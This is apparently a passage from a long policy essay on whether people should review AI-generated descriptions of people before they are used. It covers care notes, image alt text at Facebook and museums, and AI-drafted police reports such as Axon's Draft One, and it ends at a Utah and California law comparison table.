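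Whether a reviewer can stop an error also depends on what kind it is. Crootof and colleagues describe three kinds of correction: fixing a plain mistake, adjusting a reasonable conclusion to circumstances the system didn't know about, and counteracting a bias. They give the example of adjusting a risk estimate that assumes a patient can have blood transfusions, when the patient's religion forbids them. A caseworker could similarly adjust a draft that assumes Helen can call on a neighbour who has moved away. Bias is much harder for the caseworker to correct, because she sees one note at a time.

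The best case against premise 4 comes from TransUnion's own files. Comparing birth dates would have removed many of the false matches at a tiny fraction of the cost of human reviewers. A law that required the company to hire reviewers but left the name-matching rule unchanged would have been wasteful.

This objection works well for errors that have a known cause and a database field to check against. Errors in open-ended text often have neither. No record holds the correct answer to whether Helen "seemed withdrawn", and a second program can only flag for the caseworker that the recording doesn't obviously support it. Still, the objection does show that organisations should apply the cheap fix first. The case for human review then depends on the errors that remain.

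### A description that someone answers for

Suppose Helen does see her care note, and it says she was "confused about her medication". She might ask who thought so, what she did to give that impression, and whether that person still believes it. If software wrote the sentence and nobody read it before it was filed, no one can tell her.

The argument from answerability is that when an organisation uses a serious description of a person, somebody should have examined it, be able to give reasons for it, and accept the consequences if those reasons are bad. On this view, the council owes her such a person whatever the error rate, because even a true description may leave her with nobody to ask about it.

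European law has long reflected this idea. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) explores the history of data protection law on automated decisions and the role of dignity in it. The EU first adopted a rule on such decisions in the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. According to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, the European Commission wanted to let people influence decisions about them, stop officials from shifting responsibility to machines, and avoid treating people as objects. These reasons would apply even if machines made no more mistakes than officials do.

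Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human might play in an automated system, and correcting its output is only one of them. A person may also be there to give reasons for the result, protect the dignity of those it affects, take responsibility, slow things down, or fill the "warm body" role, which exists to preserve somebody's job. They complain that lawmakers rarely specify which role they have in mind, so nobody can tell afterwards whether adding the human worked. A reviewer who is there to catch errors should be judged by the errors caught, while one who is there to give Helen reasons should be judged by whether she can reach that person and get a proper answer.

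A sceptic will reply that the council can answer for the note without reviewing it first. When Helen complains, it can investigate, apologise and pay compensation. In an earlier article on automation law, Jones argued that humans will always be in the loop because people and automated systems depend on each other. Someone chose the transcription tool, and they or someone else could be made to explain it.

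That reply is strong when the subject knows about the description and can ask about it. An investigator who plays the recording a month later may give Helen better reasons than a caseworker who skimmed the draft on the day. The reply is much weaker when she never learns that the note exists, because no complaint will start an investigation. Then only someone who examined the description before anyone used it can be ready to answer for it. So answerability is a good reason to always name a responsible person, but it supports prior review mainly for descriptions that their subjects never learn about.

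### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who are blamed when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and the technology is protected.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Plant managers had known for weeks that a pipe was clogging but had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed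 it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while that software was driving. Yet the local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may have been partly to blame, since she may have been looking at her phone. But people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in a second, and Uber had designed her job to require that.

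Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could detect the malfunction only when patients reported pain, and that months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story became public. Her comparison suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when the news breaks quickly and they appear to have had a chance to intervene.

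A reviewer's signature creates that appearance. If a note with invented suicidal thoughts reaches Helen's doctor, the council can point to the caseworker who approved it, even if she had forty others to approve that afternoon. So can the supplier, whose instructions probably told users to check every draft. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but formal blame can be assigned in the same way. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors after a confusing navigation console let the crew transfer steering control without realising it. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, but nobody responsible for developing the console is known to have faced consequences.

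This is a serious objection to review rules that require little more than a signature, because they could leave Helen no safer while giving everyone above the caseworker an excuse. Somebody can still be asked to answer for the note, but the objection shows that each person should answer only for what they could control. A caseworker who had the recording and enough time can fairly answer for whether Helen said what the note reports. If a manager gave the caseworker forty notes to check in an afternoon, the manager should answer for the checks she couldn't do. The supplier should answer for fabrications it knew its tool produced. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) makes a related argument about the law. It argues that failures in human-in-the-loop set-ups are often outside the human's control, and suggests assigning responsibility according to how each set-up works, to avoid "scapegoating"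 the human.

### If the software made fewer mistakes than its reviewers

If a drafting tool puts a false statement in two of every 1,000 care notes, and caseworkers writing notes from memory get something wrong in 20 of every 1,000, should the council still require caseworkers to review the tool's drafts?

Human review could still reduce errors even if the tool makes fewer than the caseworkers do. The tool mishears words, while caseworkers forget things, so they may make different mistakes. If caseworkers change a draft only where the recording contradicts it, they might correct one of the tool's two false notes per 1,000 and introduce no new errors. The reviewed notes would then contain one error per 1,000, fewer than either the tool or the caseworkers would produce alone.

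But suppose the reviewers correct one of two false notes and, trusting their memories, introduce mistakes into four that were right, leaving five errors. The argument from error then fails because review introduces more errors than it corrects, and anyone who supported review for the sake of accuracy should want it to stop.

The argument from answerability still holds, since Helen would have nobody to ask about an unreviewed note. But requiring review now means accepting three extra false notes in every 1,000. Crootof and colleagues accept that a lawmaker may reasonably want a human involved even if performance suffers somewhat. Accepting the extra errors looks foolish for a routine record of what Helen ate for breakfast. It is more defensible for an accusation that her son is stealing from her, because a person should be prepared to stand behind an accusation.

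The council could also keep someone answerable with less effort. It could leave the drafts alone, tell Helen that the note exists, and give her the name of a person who must play the recording and explain or correct any sentence she challenges. That would meet most of the demand without the extra errors. So under these assumptions, the remaining argument no longer clearly supports prior review, except where the council can't or won't tell her about the note.

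### Criteria for choosing what to review

Both arguments support review for some representations and not others. Five questions help to separate them.

*Severity* is how much the subject could lose if the description were wrong. *Reversibility* is how far a later correction would undo the damage. *Contestability* is how much the claim depends on judgement. Calling someone "confused" requires judgement, unlike stating her date of birth. *Reliance* is how many readers will act on the description, how soon, and whether they have other information. The subject's *power to answer* depends on whether she will see the description before others use it and can get it changed.

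An error in the minutes of a residents' meeting would be much less serious than TransUnion's alerts. Suppose an AI tool writes the minutes of a meeting in Helen's building and emails them to the twelve people who attended, including her. It writes that she was "unhappy about the new bin store", when she had only asked what it cost.

| Criterion | Terrorist alert on a credit report | Minutes of the residents' meeting |
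|---|---|---|
| Severity | The loss of a car, a loan or a job | Mild embarrassment |
| Reversibility | Poor, because businesses have already acted on reports they bought | Good, because one email reaches every reader |
| Contestability | Low, because birth dates and other identifiers settle most matches | Fairly high, because "unhappy" is a matter of interpretation |
| Reliance | A dealer may refuse a sale on the spot | Nobody has to act, and the readers heard her speak |
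| Power to answer | Ramirez learned of the alert when he lost the sale | Helen gets the minutes when everyone else does |

Severity should come first, and these considerations should not simply be added up. If the possible loss is small, a line at the bottom inviting corrections is enough. The minutes are the more contestable of the two documents, but that doesn't justify requiring anyone to review them, because so little depends on them. If the possible loss is large, the next question is whether anyone is likely to catch the error before it does damage. Often the subject can, if she sees the description in time, and sometimes the reader can. Prior review makes most sense when neither can.

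How contestable a claim is affects who or what should check it. For TransUnion's alerts, software should first compare birth dates and other identifiers, and a person should examine the remaining matches before a report goes out. A dealer with a customer waiting might dislike the delay, but it would affect far fewer people than the original flags did. For a highly contestable claim, such as a judgement about someone's state of mind, software has much less to compare, so a person has to do more of the checking.

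The answers can change when someone uses a description for a new purpose. If Helen's landlord later produces the minutes at an eviction hearing as evidence that she is a difficult tenant, she could lose her home, and the people judging her will not have been at the meeting. Someone should check the minutes before they are used as evidence, even though they didn't need checking before they were emailed to her neighbours.

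## Describing race, gender, age and disability in images

Suppose a blind former colleague of Helen's opens the hospital's web page to find out who came to the anniversary party. His screen reader reads the caption "a nurse talking to two men" aloud. He has no reason to suspect that the nurse is Helen.

The hospital's site uses the caption as alt text, the description a web page attaches to an image for screen readers. A blind reader may have no other way to know what the photograph shows. Helen wants the caption to describe her properly, and that reader wants to know what sighted readers can see. Holding the caption back until someone has checked it protects Helen from the error but leaves the blind reader without a description in the meantime.

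Images online often have no description. Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, cite estimates that large commercial and news sites described about 72% of their images in 2018, but only 0.1% of images posted on Twitter in 2019 had descriptions. They interviewed 25 screen reader users, and 24 of them frequently ignored images without descriptions. Asking other people for help could feel like burdening them, and it was slow, with one crowdsourcing service taking more than two minutes to describe an image. Platforms automated descriptions because the people who uploaded photographs mostly weren't writing them.

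### How Facebook chose its words

Facebook launched automatic alt text in 2016. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compared Facebook's published policies with the public written guidelines of two museums. It did not test the software, so it covers only stated policy up to early 2021.

Facebook first had thirty people review a random selection of 200,000 photographs and pick three to ten prominent concepts in each. It then ranked these concepts by frequency and kept the top 200 as candidates.

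Facebook then removed 103 of the 200 concepts, leaving 97. It removed every gender word because it considered gender "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent" than a photograph may show. It also removed adjectives that depend on context, such as "young" and "happy", and concepts that were hard for software to learn, such as "landmark". It kept "baby" and "child", as well as "beard" and "jewelry", from which a listener might still guess someone's gender.

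The last filter was a confidence threshold of about 80% for showing a concept, and up to 98% for a few sensitive ones. A Facebook representative suggested that race was one of these. Facebook's 2016 engineering post gave a minimum *precision* of 0.8, rising to 0.99 for some concepts. Precision is the share of a label's appearances that are correct, so a concept at the minimum could be wrong one time in five.

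The software assembled the remaining concepts into a sentence such as "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor." Facebook said the sentence began with "may contain" because no human had written or reviewed the description. It had also tried attaching a confidence level to each concept, but users found this cumbersome and hard to interpret.

Facebook considered having the person who uploaded a photograph approve its description beforehand. The company worried that blind users would feel indebted to their friends, and that uploaders would do a lot of work on descriptions nobody might ever hear. It relied on removing certain words and setting high thresholds instead of using a reviewer.

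The descriptions were cautious and often nearly useless. The artist and researcher Lior Zalmanson collected Facebook's descriptions of famous photographs. Its description of a photograph of President Kennedy's car moments before his assassination was "Ten people, car". Some description was still better than none, and Facebook's researchers reported in *Automatic Alt-text* (2017) that blind participants in laboratory tests reacted positively.

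Most sighted users never saw Facebook's image descriptions until an outage in July 2019 replaced pictures with their alt text. Similarly, Helen doesn't use a screen reader, so she could visit the hospital's page every week without learning that its alt text calls her a nurse.

In 2020 Google stopped its image-tagging service from returning the labels "man" and "woman", saying that appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender. A confidence threshold for these labels, however high, would not have addressed that objection. Amazon's service was still predicting "male" or "female" from faces in April 2021.

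### What the museums told their describers

The museums in the comparison were the Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago (MCA) and Cooper Hewitt, the Smithsonian's design museum in New York. Both used human describers and had far fewer images to describe than Facebook did. Cooper Hewitt started from the principle that sighted people should share whatever they can see. It warned that worrying about political correctness tends to make describers omit information.

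| | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt | MCA Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and skin tone | Race only at very high confidence; no public rule on skin tone | Skin tone when clearly visible; ethnicity when known and verified | Skin tone when clearly visible; race or ethnicity when "obvious and known" |
| Gender | No gender words | Named when "clearly performed and/or verifiable"; otherwise "person" and "they" | "Person", unless gender is both evident and verifiable |
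| Age | "Baby" and "child", but not "young" | Terms from "baby" to "older person" | Nearly the same terms |
| Disability | No published rule | Physical disabilities included; examples mention a wheelchair, not the word "disabled" | No rule |

Cooper Hewitt allows a describer to call someone a woman based on how she presents herself. The MCA has a similar rule but also requires that the describer be able to verify her gender. That would be easy for Helen, who is well known at the hospital, but often impossible for a stranger in the background of a street photograph.

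Other institutions disagree more sharply. The National Gallery of Art's *Collection Image Descriptions*, written in 2022 for human authors, tells them to describe the skin colour, not the race, of every person in a picture. It allows exceptions, particularly for black-and-white photographs. Getty's *Alt Text* guide advises authors to leave out both skin tone and race unless the surrounding text gives a compelling reason to include them. A reviewer following the National Gallery's guide might add "brown skin" to a description, while one following Getty's might delete it. A law requiring human review would not resolve this disagreement.

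Leaving skin tone out isn't neutral either. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* asks authors to consider what a reader imagines on hearing only "a person", a question from the accessibility specialist Léonie Watson. Some of Bennett and colleagues' interviewees thought audiences imagine someone white, cisgender and non-disabled unless told otherwise.

### Accuracy, categories and context

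Hanley and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty in these descriptions. First, the software may fail to recognise what is in the picture. Second, race, gender and disability are social categories without fixed boundaries, and a photograph may not show which category someone belongs to. Third, whether a true and visible detail is worth mentioning depends on context.

They use a wheelchair to show why answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Software can probably recognise most wheelchairs with high confidence, so technical accuracy is not much of an obstacle. "Wheelchair" is also a reasonably clear category that people can identify by sight, much more easily than "woman", "young" or "Asian". Neither point settles whether the description should mention the wheelchair. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, called this information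 critical in some contexts and of no interest in others. In a photograph of a protest about step-free access, leaving it out would hide the point of the picture. In a group portrait of twelve surgeons, mentioning one surgeon's wheelchair and nothing about the other eleven would reduce that person to the wheelchair.

A human reviewer can remove most of the technical uncertainty, since anyone who looks at the photograph can tell a wheelchair from an office chair, or a dog from a child. But some apparent recognition errors are guesses about things the picture doesn't show, such as whether Helen is a doctor. A reviewer at the hospital might know her, while a contractor checking captions from another city would have only her clothes to go on, as the software did.

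Categories such as race and gender are harder to review. A reviewer can ask Helen how she describes herself or look for a public profile she wrote, which an image classifier can't do. Looking at the photograph again adds very little, even if the reviewer feels sure. The museums' own examples assign people genders, and Hanley and colleagues point out that greater accuracy or tact doesn't answer the objection to classifying people in the first place. Even research on representational harm can depend on such classifications. Wang and colleagues measured harms in captions using labels from people who had classified the largest person in each image as male or female and as having darker or lighter skin.

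Nobody can ask the sitter in an eighteenth-century portrait, or every member of a crowd, how they want to be described. People's answers can also go out of date. One of Bennett's interviewees, a transgender woman called Danielle in the paper, was still exploring her gender and didn't know whether this was "where I will land yet". A description she approved this year might be wrong in a few years, so one check before publication would not be enough.

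Human judgement helps most with context, if the person knows why the image is on the page. The employee who chose Helen's photograph knows that the page is about the hospital's former staff, so Helen's profession matters but not the colour of her jacket. Someone reviewing a queue of images without their pages would know much less.

Giving software the missing context can cause a new error. Monk (2026), in *What a model sees with nothing to go on*, describes an AI system that received a photograph of a medal commemorating the Treaty of Versailles, along with the object's title from the museum. The model reported the title as an inscription on the medal. Monk fixed this by withholding titles. The model was small, and a larger one might keep the title and the image apart, but a reviewer could easily miss the mistake in a quick check because the invented inscription is so plausible.

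Reviewers also don't know all of the context before publication. A close friend of Helen's might want to hear that she has cut her hair, but that detail would mean nothing to a stranger. Facebook later let users expand a description for more detail, after screen reader users said they wanted more about friends and family and less about other people.

### Words for appearance

One apparent solution is to describe people's appearance without naming their identities. A describer would mention a beard, a headscarf or a white cane rather than write "man", "Muslim" or "disabled". This leaves the people in the image free to define themselves and lets blind readers draw their own conclusions in private, as sighted readers do.

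Bennett and colleagues found strong support for this in interviews with 25 screen reader users who were also people of colour, Indigenous, non-binary or transgender. The interviewees therefore relied on descriptions and were unusually likely to be misdescribed. Nineteen knew that others had misrepresented them. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender interviewees said misrepresentation had significantly harmed them, compared with four of the 17 who were Black, Indigenous or people of colour.

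When a describer can't confirm someone's identity, 24 of the 25 thought concrete visual details were more appropriate than identity labels, but they wanted descriptions to use the subject's own words when the describer can confirm it. The American Anthropological Association's *AAA Guidelines to Create Image Descriptions* uses a portrait of someone called Nell as an example. If Nell has supplied the terms, the description can begin "Nell, a white woman with short black hair". For a describer who doesn't know Nell, the guidelines suggest mentioning light skin instead of calling Nell white.

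The researchers recruited participants through the first author's contacts and leaders of activist groups, and they acknowledge that these participants probably knew more about AI and fairness than a random sample would. The figure of 24 therefore doesn't come from a representative sample of blind people, but it is still valuable evidence because the participants had thought hard about the problem from both sides.

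Some participants worried that "light" and "dark" encourage colourism, prejudice based on the shade of a person's skin. One interviewee, Hoang, asked what "medium skin tone" could mean to someone who has never perceived colour. A few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly because they would find that affirming. Two participants thought that a sighted describer who makes an assumption about identity should share it, since avoiding ordinary words withholds information from blind people.

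Readers may also draw their own conclusions from very little information. Hanley and colleagues give the example of a description containing only "person" and "red nail polish". A sighted viewer has hundreds of other cues, but the reader has only one, and may give the nail polish far too much weight. Social categories also influence which visible details describers mention. In a society where almost everyone had the same skin tone, describers might never think to mention it. Elsewhere, they notice it partly because people already use it to sort each other into races.

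Another option is to name people and describe them less. Facebook eventually used face recognition for this, but only for users who had opted in. Helen's former colleague would learn far more from a name than from "a person with short grey hair", though a stranger would learn almost nothing from it. Hanley and colleagues also worry that people might feel pressured to accept face recognition to avoid being described badly.

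Despite these limits, appearance words make a reviewer's job much easier. Suppose the hospital photographs Helen again after her fall and the draft alt text reads "a disabled woman at a party". To approve it, a reviewer would have to know how Helen thinks of herself. The reviewer could check "a person with short grey hair, leaning on a walking stick" against the photograph alone, but would still have to decide whether to mention the stick.

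The interviewees disagreed about whether AI should describe race, gender and disability. Six supported releasing such descriptions, nine wanted companies to wait, and ten doubted that the technology was appropriate. One supporter, Parker, preferred "something rather than nothing", even if some identities were wrong. Tracey, who wanted companies to wait, dreaded having to correct a misgendering description after every upload. Bennett and colleagues recommended that automation help people write descriptions. This goes further than having a person review descriptions before publication, because a person would write them.

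### Newer models describe more

Facebook's early system could use only the concepts on its list. Multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, write whole paragraphs and answer follow-up questions. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of visually impaired people using the description tool Be My AI, found that the tool readily stated people's gender, approximate age and ethnicity, including "East Asian". These are largely the categories that Facebook and Google had restricted in their earlier systems.

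Users appreciated the detail, but eight participants found some of it inaccurate or insensitive, particularly about gender and age. Three said the tool had got someone's gender wrong. Some errors were trivial, such as giving a participant's daughter's age as one year too high. One user suggested that the tool say "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman". This is close to the rule Bennett's interviewees favoured, though it still uses a gendered word.

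Human review before each answer would defeat the purpose of a tool like this, because someone who photographs a room to find out who is in it wants an answer before those people leave. The user also chose to ask, and a mistaken answer reaches one listener rather than every visitor to a web page.

Fluent descriptions can make errors harder to suspect. *CANVAS* (2026) compared three multimodal models on the same 50 artworks and found all three weak at describing spatial arrangement and signalling uncertainty. It also notes that blind users tend to trust fluent captions and fill in missing details themselves. Facebook's clumsy phrase "may contain" did warn listeners that a description was uncertain.

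Many blind users are well aware of the risk. In *Signals of Provenance* (2025), an interview study about labels on AI-generated media, a blind participant said that people should "never rely on those automatically generated descriptions". Facebook had described a photograph of a puppy in someone's lap as a child and a cat. Bennett's interviewees also said they distrusted such descriptions, but Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that screen reader users trust them more than they should. Users can know that some descriptions are wrong but have no way to tell which ones.

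Small changes in a request may also change how a model portrays someone. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this by asking models to describe the person in an image, then asking again with the suggestion that the person may have a disability. Another version of the request tells the model to stay factual and avoid stereotypes. A separate model compares the descriptions for added bias or unwarranted assumptions. That model isn't given the image, so it can detect when a description becomes more pitying but can't tell which description fits the photograph. A human reviewer who saw only the second description could check it against the photograph, but wouldn't know that the first had called the woman "confident" where the second called her "brave".

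### Which institutions require a check

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, call for text alternatives to images (alt text) but don't require a person to write or check them. Bennett and colleagues explain that, under the standard, alt text should give the most important information missing from the surrounding text, and that best practices offer little help with describing people. A website can fail the standard because its alt text is missing or useless, but not because it used software to write good alt text.

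University and museum guidance mostly covers how to word descriptions. Washington State University's *Case Study 9.6* describes guidelines from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill that draw on Bennett and colleagues' advice to consider what screen reader users need. Cooper Hewitt's *On Striving for Digital Inclusion* calls the museum's guidelines a "living document" because the language of race, gender and identity keeps changing. These guidelines would help a reviewer, but advice on writing descriptions doesn't require anyone to check them.

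The National Gallery's *Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy* tells staff to review all output from generative AI tools before using it, but the gallery seems to have handled alt text differently. *National Gallery of Art in Washington Uses AI to Automate Artwork Descriptions* (2026), from the arts newsletter Fakewhale, reports that the gallery put automatic descriptions of more than 140,000 works online. The gallery labels them as automatic and plans for staff to review them gradually, starting with the most-viewed images.

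If that report is right, most of these descriptions reached the public before anyone had checked them. Checking popular images first is a sensible way to reduce how many people hear an error. But Fakewhale objects that famous works then get reliable descriptions first and neglected artists wait longest. Page views are also a poor guide to which images show living people or have descriptions with doubtful identity words.

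The Cleveland Museum of Art uses software to choose what people check. According to the museum's *Making Art Accessible to All*, staff and disabled-led accessibility consultants developed a style guide and wrote sample descriptions by hand, then paused for more than a year because AI models couldn't follow the guide well enough. By 2025 the models had improved, and the museum used Google's Gemini to describe most of its more than 68,000 objects.

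Before publication, another program scores how well each description matches its image. The score is a cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers, one representing the image (u) and the other the text (v):

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Descriptions that reach the museum's threshold go online without a person reading them, and staff review the rest.

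This should catch a description attached to the wrong picture, but it is much less suited to identity. "A nurse in a blue jacket talking to two men" matches most of Helen's photograph and could easily score well. The score also can't show whether the person in a portrait would accept the word "woman". Visitors can report problems through a form, and human-written text can replace AI text but never the reverse. The Cleveland Museum of Art is stricter about experiments, and promises in *AI in Service of Art, Learning, and Accessibility* that exploratory AI projects won't go public without human review and approval.

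More museums may follow. Cleveland belongs to a working group of US art museums that has spent two years exploring AI image descriptions, according to MCN (2026), an association for people who work with museum technology.

For most of a museum's collection, it is reasonable to publish AI-generated descriptions first and review them later, since many of the images show vases, landscapes or people who died centuries ago. A wrong description can mislead blind visitors or demean a group, so museums should correct it, but having no description always shuts those visitors out. They also need to know whether a person has checked the text, since they can't compare it with the picture.

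Prior review is easier to justify for the hospital's page. Helen is alive, the page is public, and she is unlikely ever to hear the alt text that describes her. The hospital could still publish "three people talking at a party" immediately and hold back only the words about her identity or profession until she replies. Someone who knows her could ask what she would like the description to include. If she agrees to "Dr Helen Marsh, who retired from the hospital, talking to two former colleagues", the blind man who used to work with her will know that she was there.

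## Police reports and care records drafted by AI

A wrong caption on the hospital's page might never harm Helen, but people usually read police reports and care records to decide something. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that a police report is generally the only written record of an arrest, a reported crime or a car crash. Prosecutors use it to decide on charges, insurers use it to decide who pays, and officers rely on it when they testify months or years later. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, adds pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy to the list.

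It is also hard for the people described in these records to correct them. A suspect may not see the report until after a prosecutor has acted on it, and a panel may have set Helen's hours of care before she thinks to ask for the caseworker's note.

But the officer was at the scene and the caseworker was in Helen's living room, so each can check the draft against what she saw and heard, and correct it.

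The officer who checks the report has a stake in its contents, because investigators study police reports when they look into misconduct, and the report may be evidence about her own behaviour. Her check can remove the software's mistakes but won't remove a false statement that suits her.

### From body camera to signature

The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police.

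Daniel Price, another invented example, lives in California and has been arguing with a neighbour about a parking space. The neighbour calls the police and says Daniel shoved him. Officer Ruiz arrives with her camera running and repeats the accusation to Daniel. He says "yeah, yeah" to show he is listening, and shakes his head.

When Ruiz stops recording, her camera uploads the audio and software transcribes it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), she can request a draft five minutes later. She chooses the recording, enters the type of incident and the level of any charge, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The program suggests details she might add, which she can type or dictate, and a language model works them into the narrative.

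Draft One uses only the words in the recording, not the video, so Daniel's shake of the head is lost. Some rival tools also analyse the video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has asked whether software might treat a "yeah" like his as a confession. If it does, the draft could read "Price acknowledged pushing his neighbour."

The draft also contains a bracketed prompt, marked INSERT, where the audio lacked something the report needs, such as a description of the neighbour's injuries. Ruiz saw a grazed elbow and types that in. She can't submit the report while a prompt remains, although she could delete it without adding anything. The prompts help only with gaps the software detects. The sentence about pushing has no prompt because the software detected no gap there.

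To catch that sentence, Ruiz has to remember the head shake or watch the recording, which she can open beside the draft if she has permission to view it. In Axon's system, when a department creates a new user role, people in that role can't view footage unless an administrator allows it, though they can still read the transcript and generate drafts. An officer without that access would be checking the draft against the same transcript that led to the error.

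Departments can turn on two further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as a claim that an international spy network was made up of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. The other requires the officer to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words, although a department can set it to warn them without blocking the report.

Neither safeguard shows whether Ruiz checked the facts. She could spot the squirrels while skimming and still miss "acknowledged pushing". Moving words around and replacing bracketed prompts with text both count towards the minimum, but an officer with a nearly perfect draft would have to rewrite correct sentences to reach that minimum.

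The default limits on use are more sensible. Draft One is off for felonies and for incidents that ended in an arrest, where a report can do a suspect the most damage, but a department can switch it on for both. If Ruiz relabels an incident to get around a block, the audit trail contains both requests.

At the end, Ruiz types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits, and believes it matches her recollection. The default wording adds that she is willing to testify to its accuracy. The report then goes to her supervisor. If her department uses another company's records system, she copies the text across instead, and she can copy up to half of it, 250 characters at a time, before she has to sign. Automation bias may lead her to leave the sentence about pushing unchanged, and she will have to defend it in court.

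### Errors that officers caught

In Heber City, Utah, a police camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the drafting software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant said this was when the department learned the importance of correcting AI-generated reports, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026).

An officer would notice an absurd error in an AI-drafted report, such as a reference to a frog, but a tired officer might miss a subtle one. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) gives the example of writing that a suspect reached *into* his waistband when he reached *toward* it. "Into" suggests that he was going for a gun.

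AI tools can also get simple facts wrong. Officers in Lafayette, Indiana, tested Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in details such as names and addresses. In emails obtained by Forbes and quoted by Techdirt, they complained that it got names and number plates wrong even when these were clear in the footage. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to a tool still in development.

A language model does more than transcribe when it drafts a police report. It infers what probably happened and may connect unrelated things. Some officers underestimate this problem. A detective in Oklahoma City claimed that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) rejects for these reasons.

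These errors are known because someone noticed them. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and his colleagues tried to compare the quality of reports more systematically. They gave 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 supervisors who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving such reports. The supervisors didn't know which reports were AI-assisted and could not guess better than chance. They rated those reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, according to SmarterArticles.

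That result is worrying for a tool whose users are supposed to correct its mistakes, but it is not a measured error rate, because the supervisors gave ratings and did not count false statements against the footage. The ACLU of Oregon also reports Adams's finding that overall quality did not reliably differ across the five things the supervisors rated. One significant difference among five is weaker evidence than it would be if they had rated only accuracy.

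### The disappearing draft

In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and on public records from dozens of police agencies. It found that Draft One did not save the text it generated. Once an officer had edited the draft, copied it into her report and closed the window, the original was gone. The report did not show which sentences the software had written.

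In a recorded discussion, an Axon product manager said the company did not store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

The logs recorded little beyond when an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement. Lafayette's police told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for that wording. Axon could identify the reports itself, and exported a list for a Colorado police department that was struggling to find them. EFF also reported that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against unread reports at least three times.

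Axon has responded to criticism of the product by saying that its safeguards make the use of AI "visible at every stage". That is partly fair, since the logs record when officers used the tool, but they don't record what it wrote.

Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, saying that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types herself. EFF replied that an officer using a word processor is the only author, whereas Draft One's text comes from a company and then goes to an officer. EFF has the better argument, because the software's first draft contains sentences Ruiz may have adopted without thinking about them, while sentences she wrote and abandoned herself would show her changing her mind.

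### Testing a review after the fact

If Ruiz's department had kept the draft, Daniel's lawyer could compare it with the recording and the final report. Suppose the recording shows Daniel shaking his head. If the false confession appears in the draft but not in the final report, Ruiz caught the error. If it appears in both, she missed it or let it stand. If it appears only in the final report, she added it.

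The comparison can also expose edits that made a report worse. Suppose the camera recorded Ruiz threatening to tow Daniel's car unless he confessed, and the draft included the threat, but she deleted it. A reader with only the final report would not suspect anything was missing.

An auditor could do the same with many reports and calculate how well the officers' reviews work:

catch rate = false statements removed in review ÷ false statements in the first drafts

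Suppose auditors compare 200 drafts with their recordings and find 40 false statements, 30 of which are absent from the final reports. The catch rate is 75%. If the officers also added 6 false statements of their own, the final reports contain 16. Without the drafts, the auditors could count those 16 but could not tell whether review had removed 30 errors or none.

If the final report is identical to the draft, Ruiz may have signed without looking, or the draft may have been right. Only checking the report against the recording can settle which. Large edits don't prove a careful review, since she may have changed only the style.

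A saved draft also doesn't show which details came from the officer's notes. Axon does not store the notes that an officer types or dictates before the software writes the draft, and its audit trail shows only that the officer supplied some. If the draft states that Daniel smelled of alcohol, Ruiz may have put that in her notes, or the model may have generated it without any basis. The footage might not show which happened, because a microphone can't record a smell.

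EFF warns that if no draft is saved, an officer whose testimony contradicts her report could blame the software for the conflicting sentence, and nobody could easily prove her wrong.

### Utah and California

Two American states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, came first. California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, followed in October.

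| | Utah SB 180 | California SB 524 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 7 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
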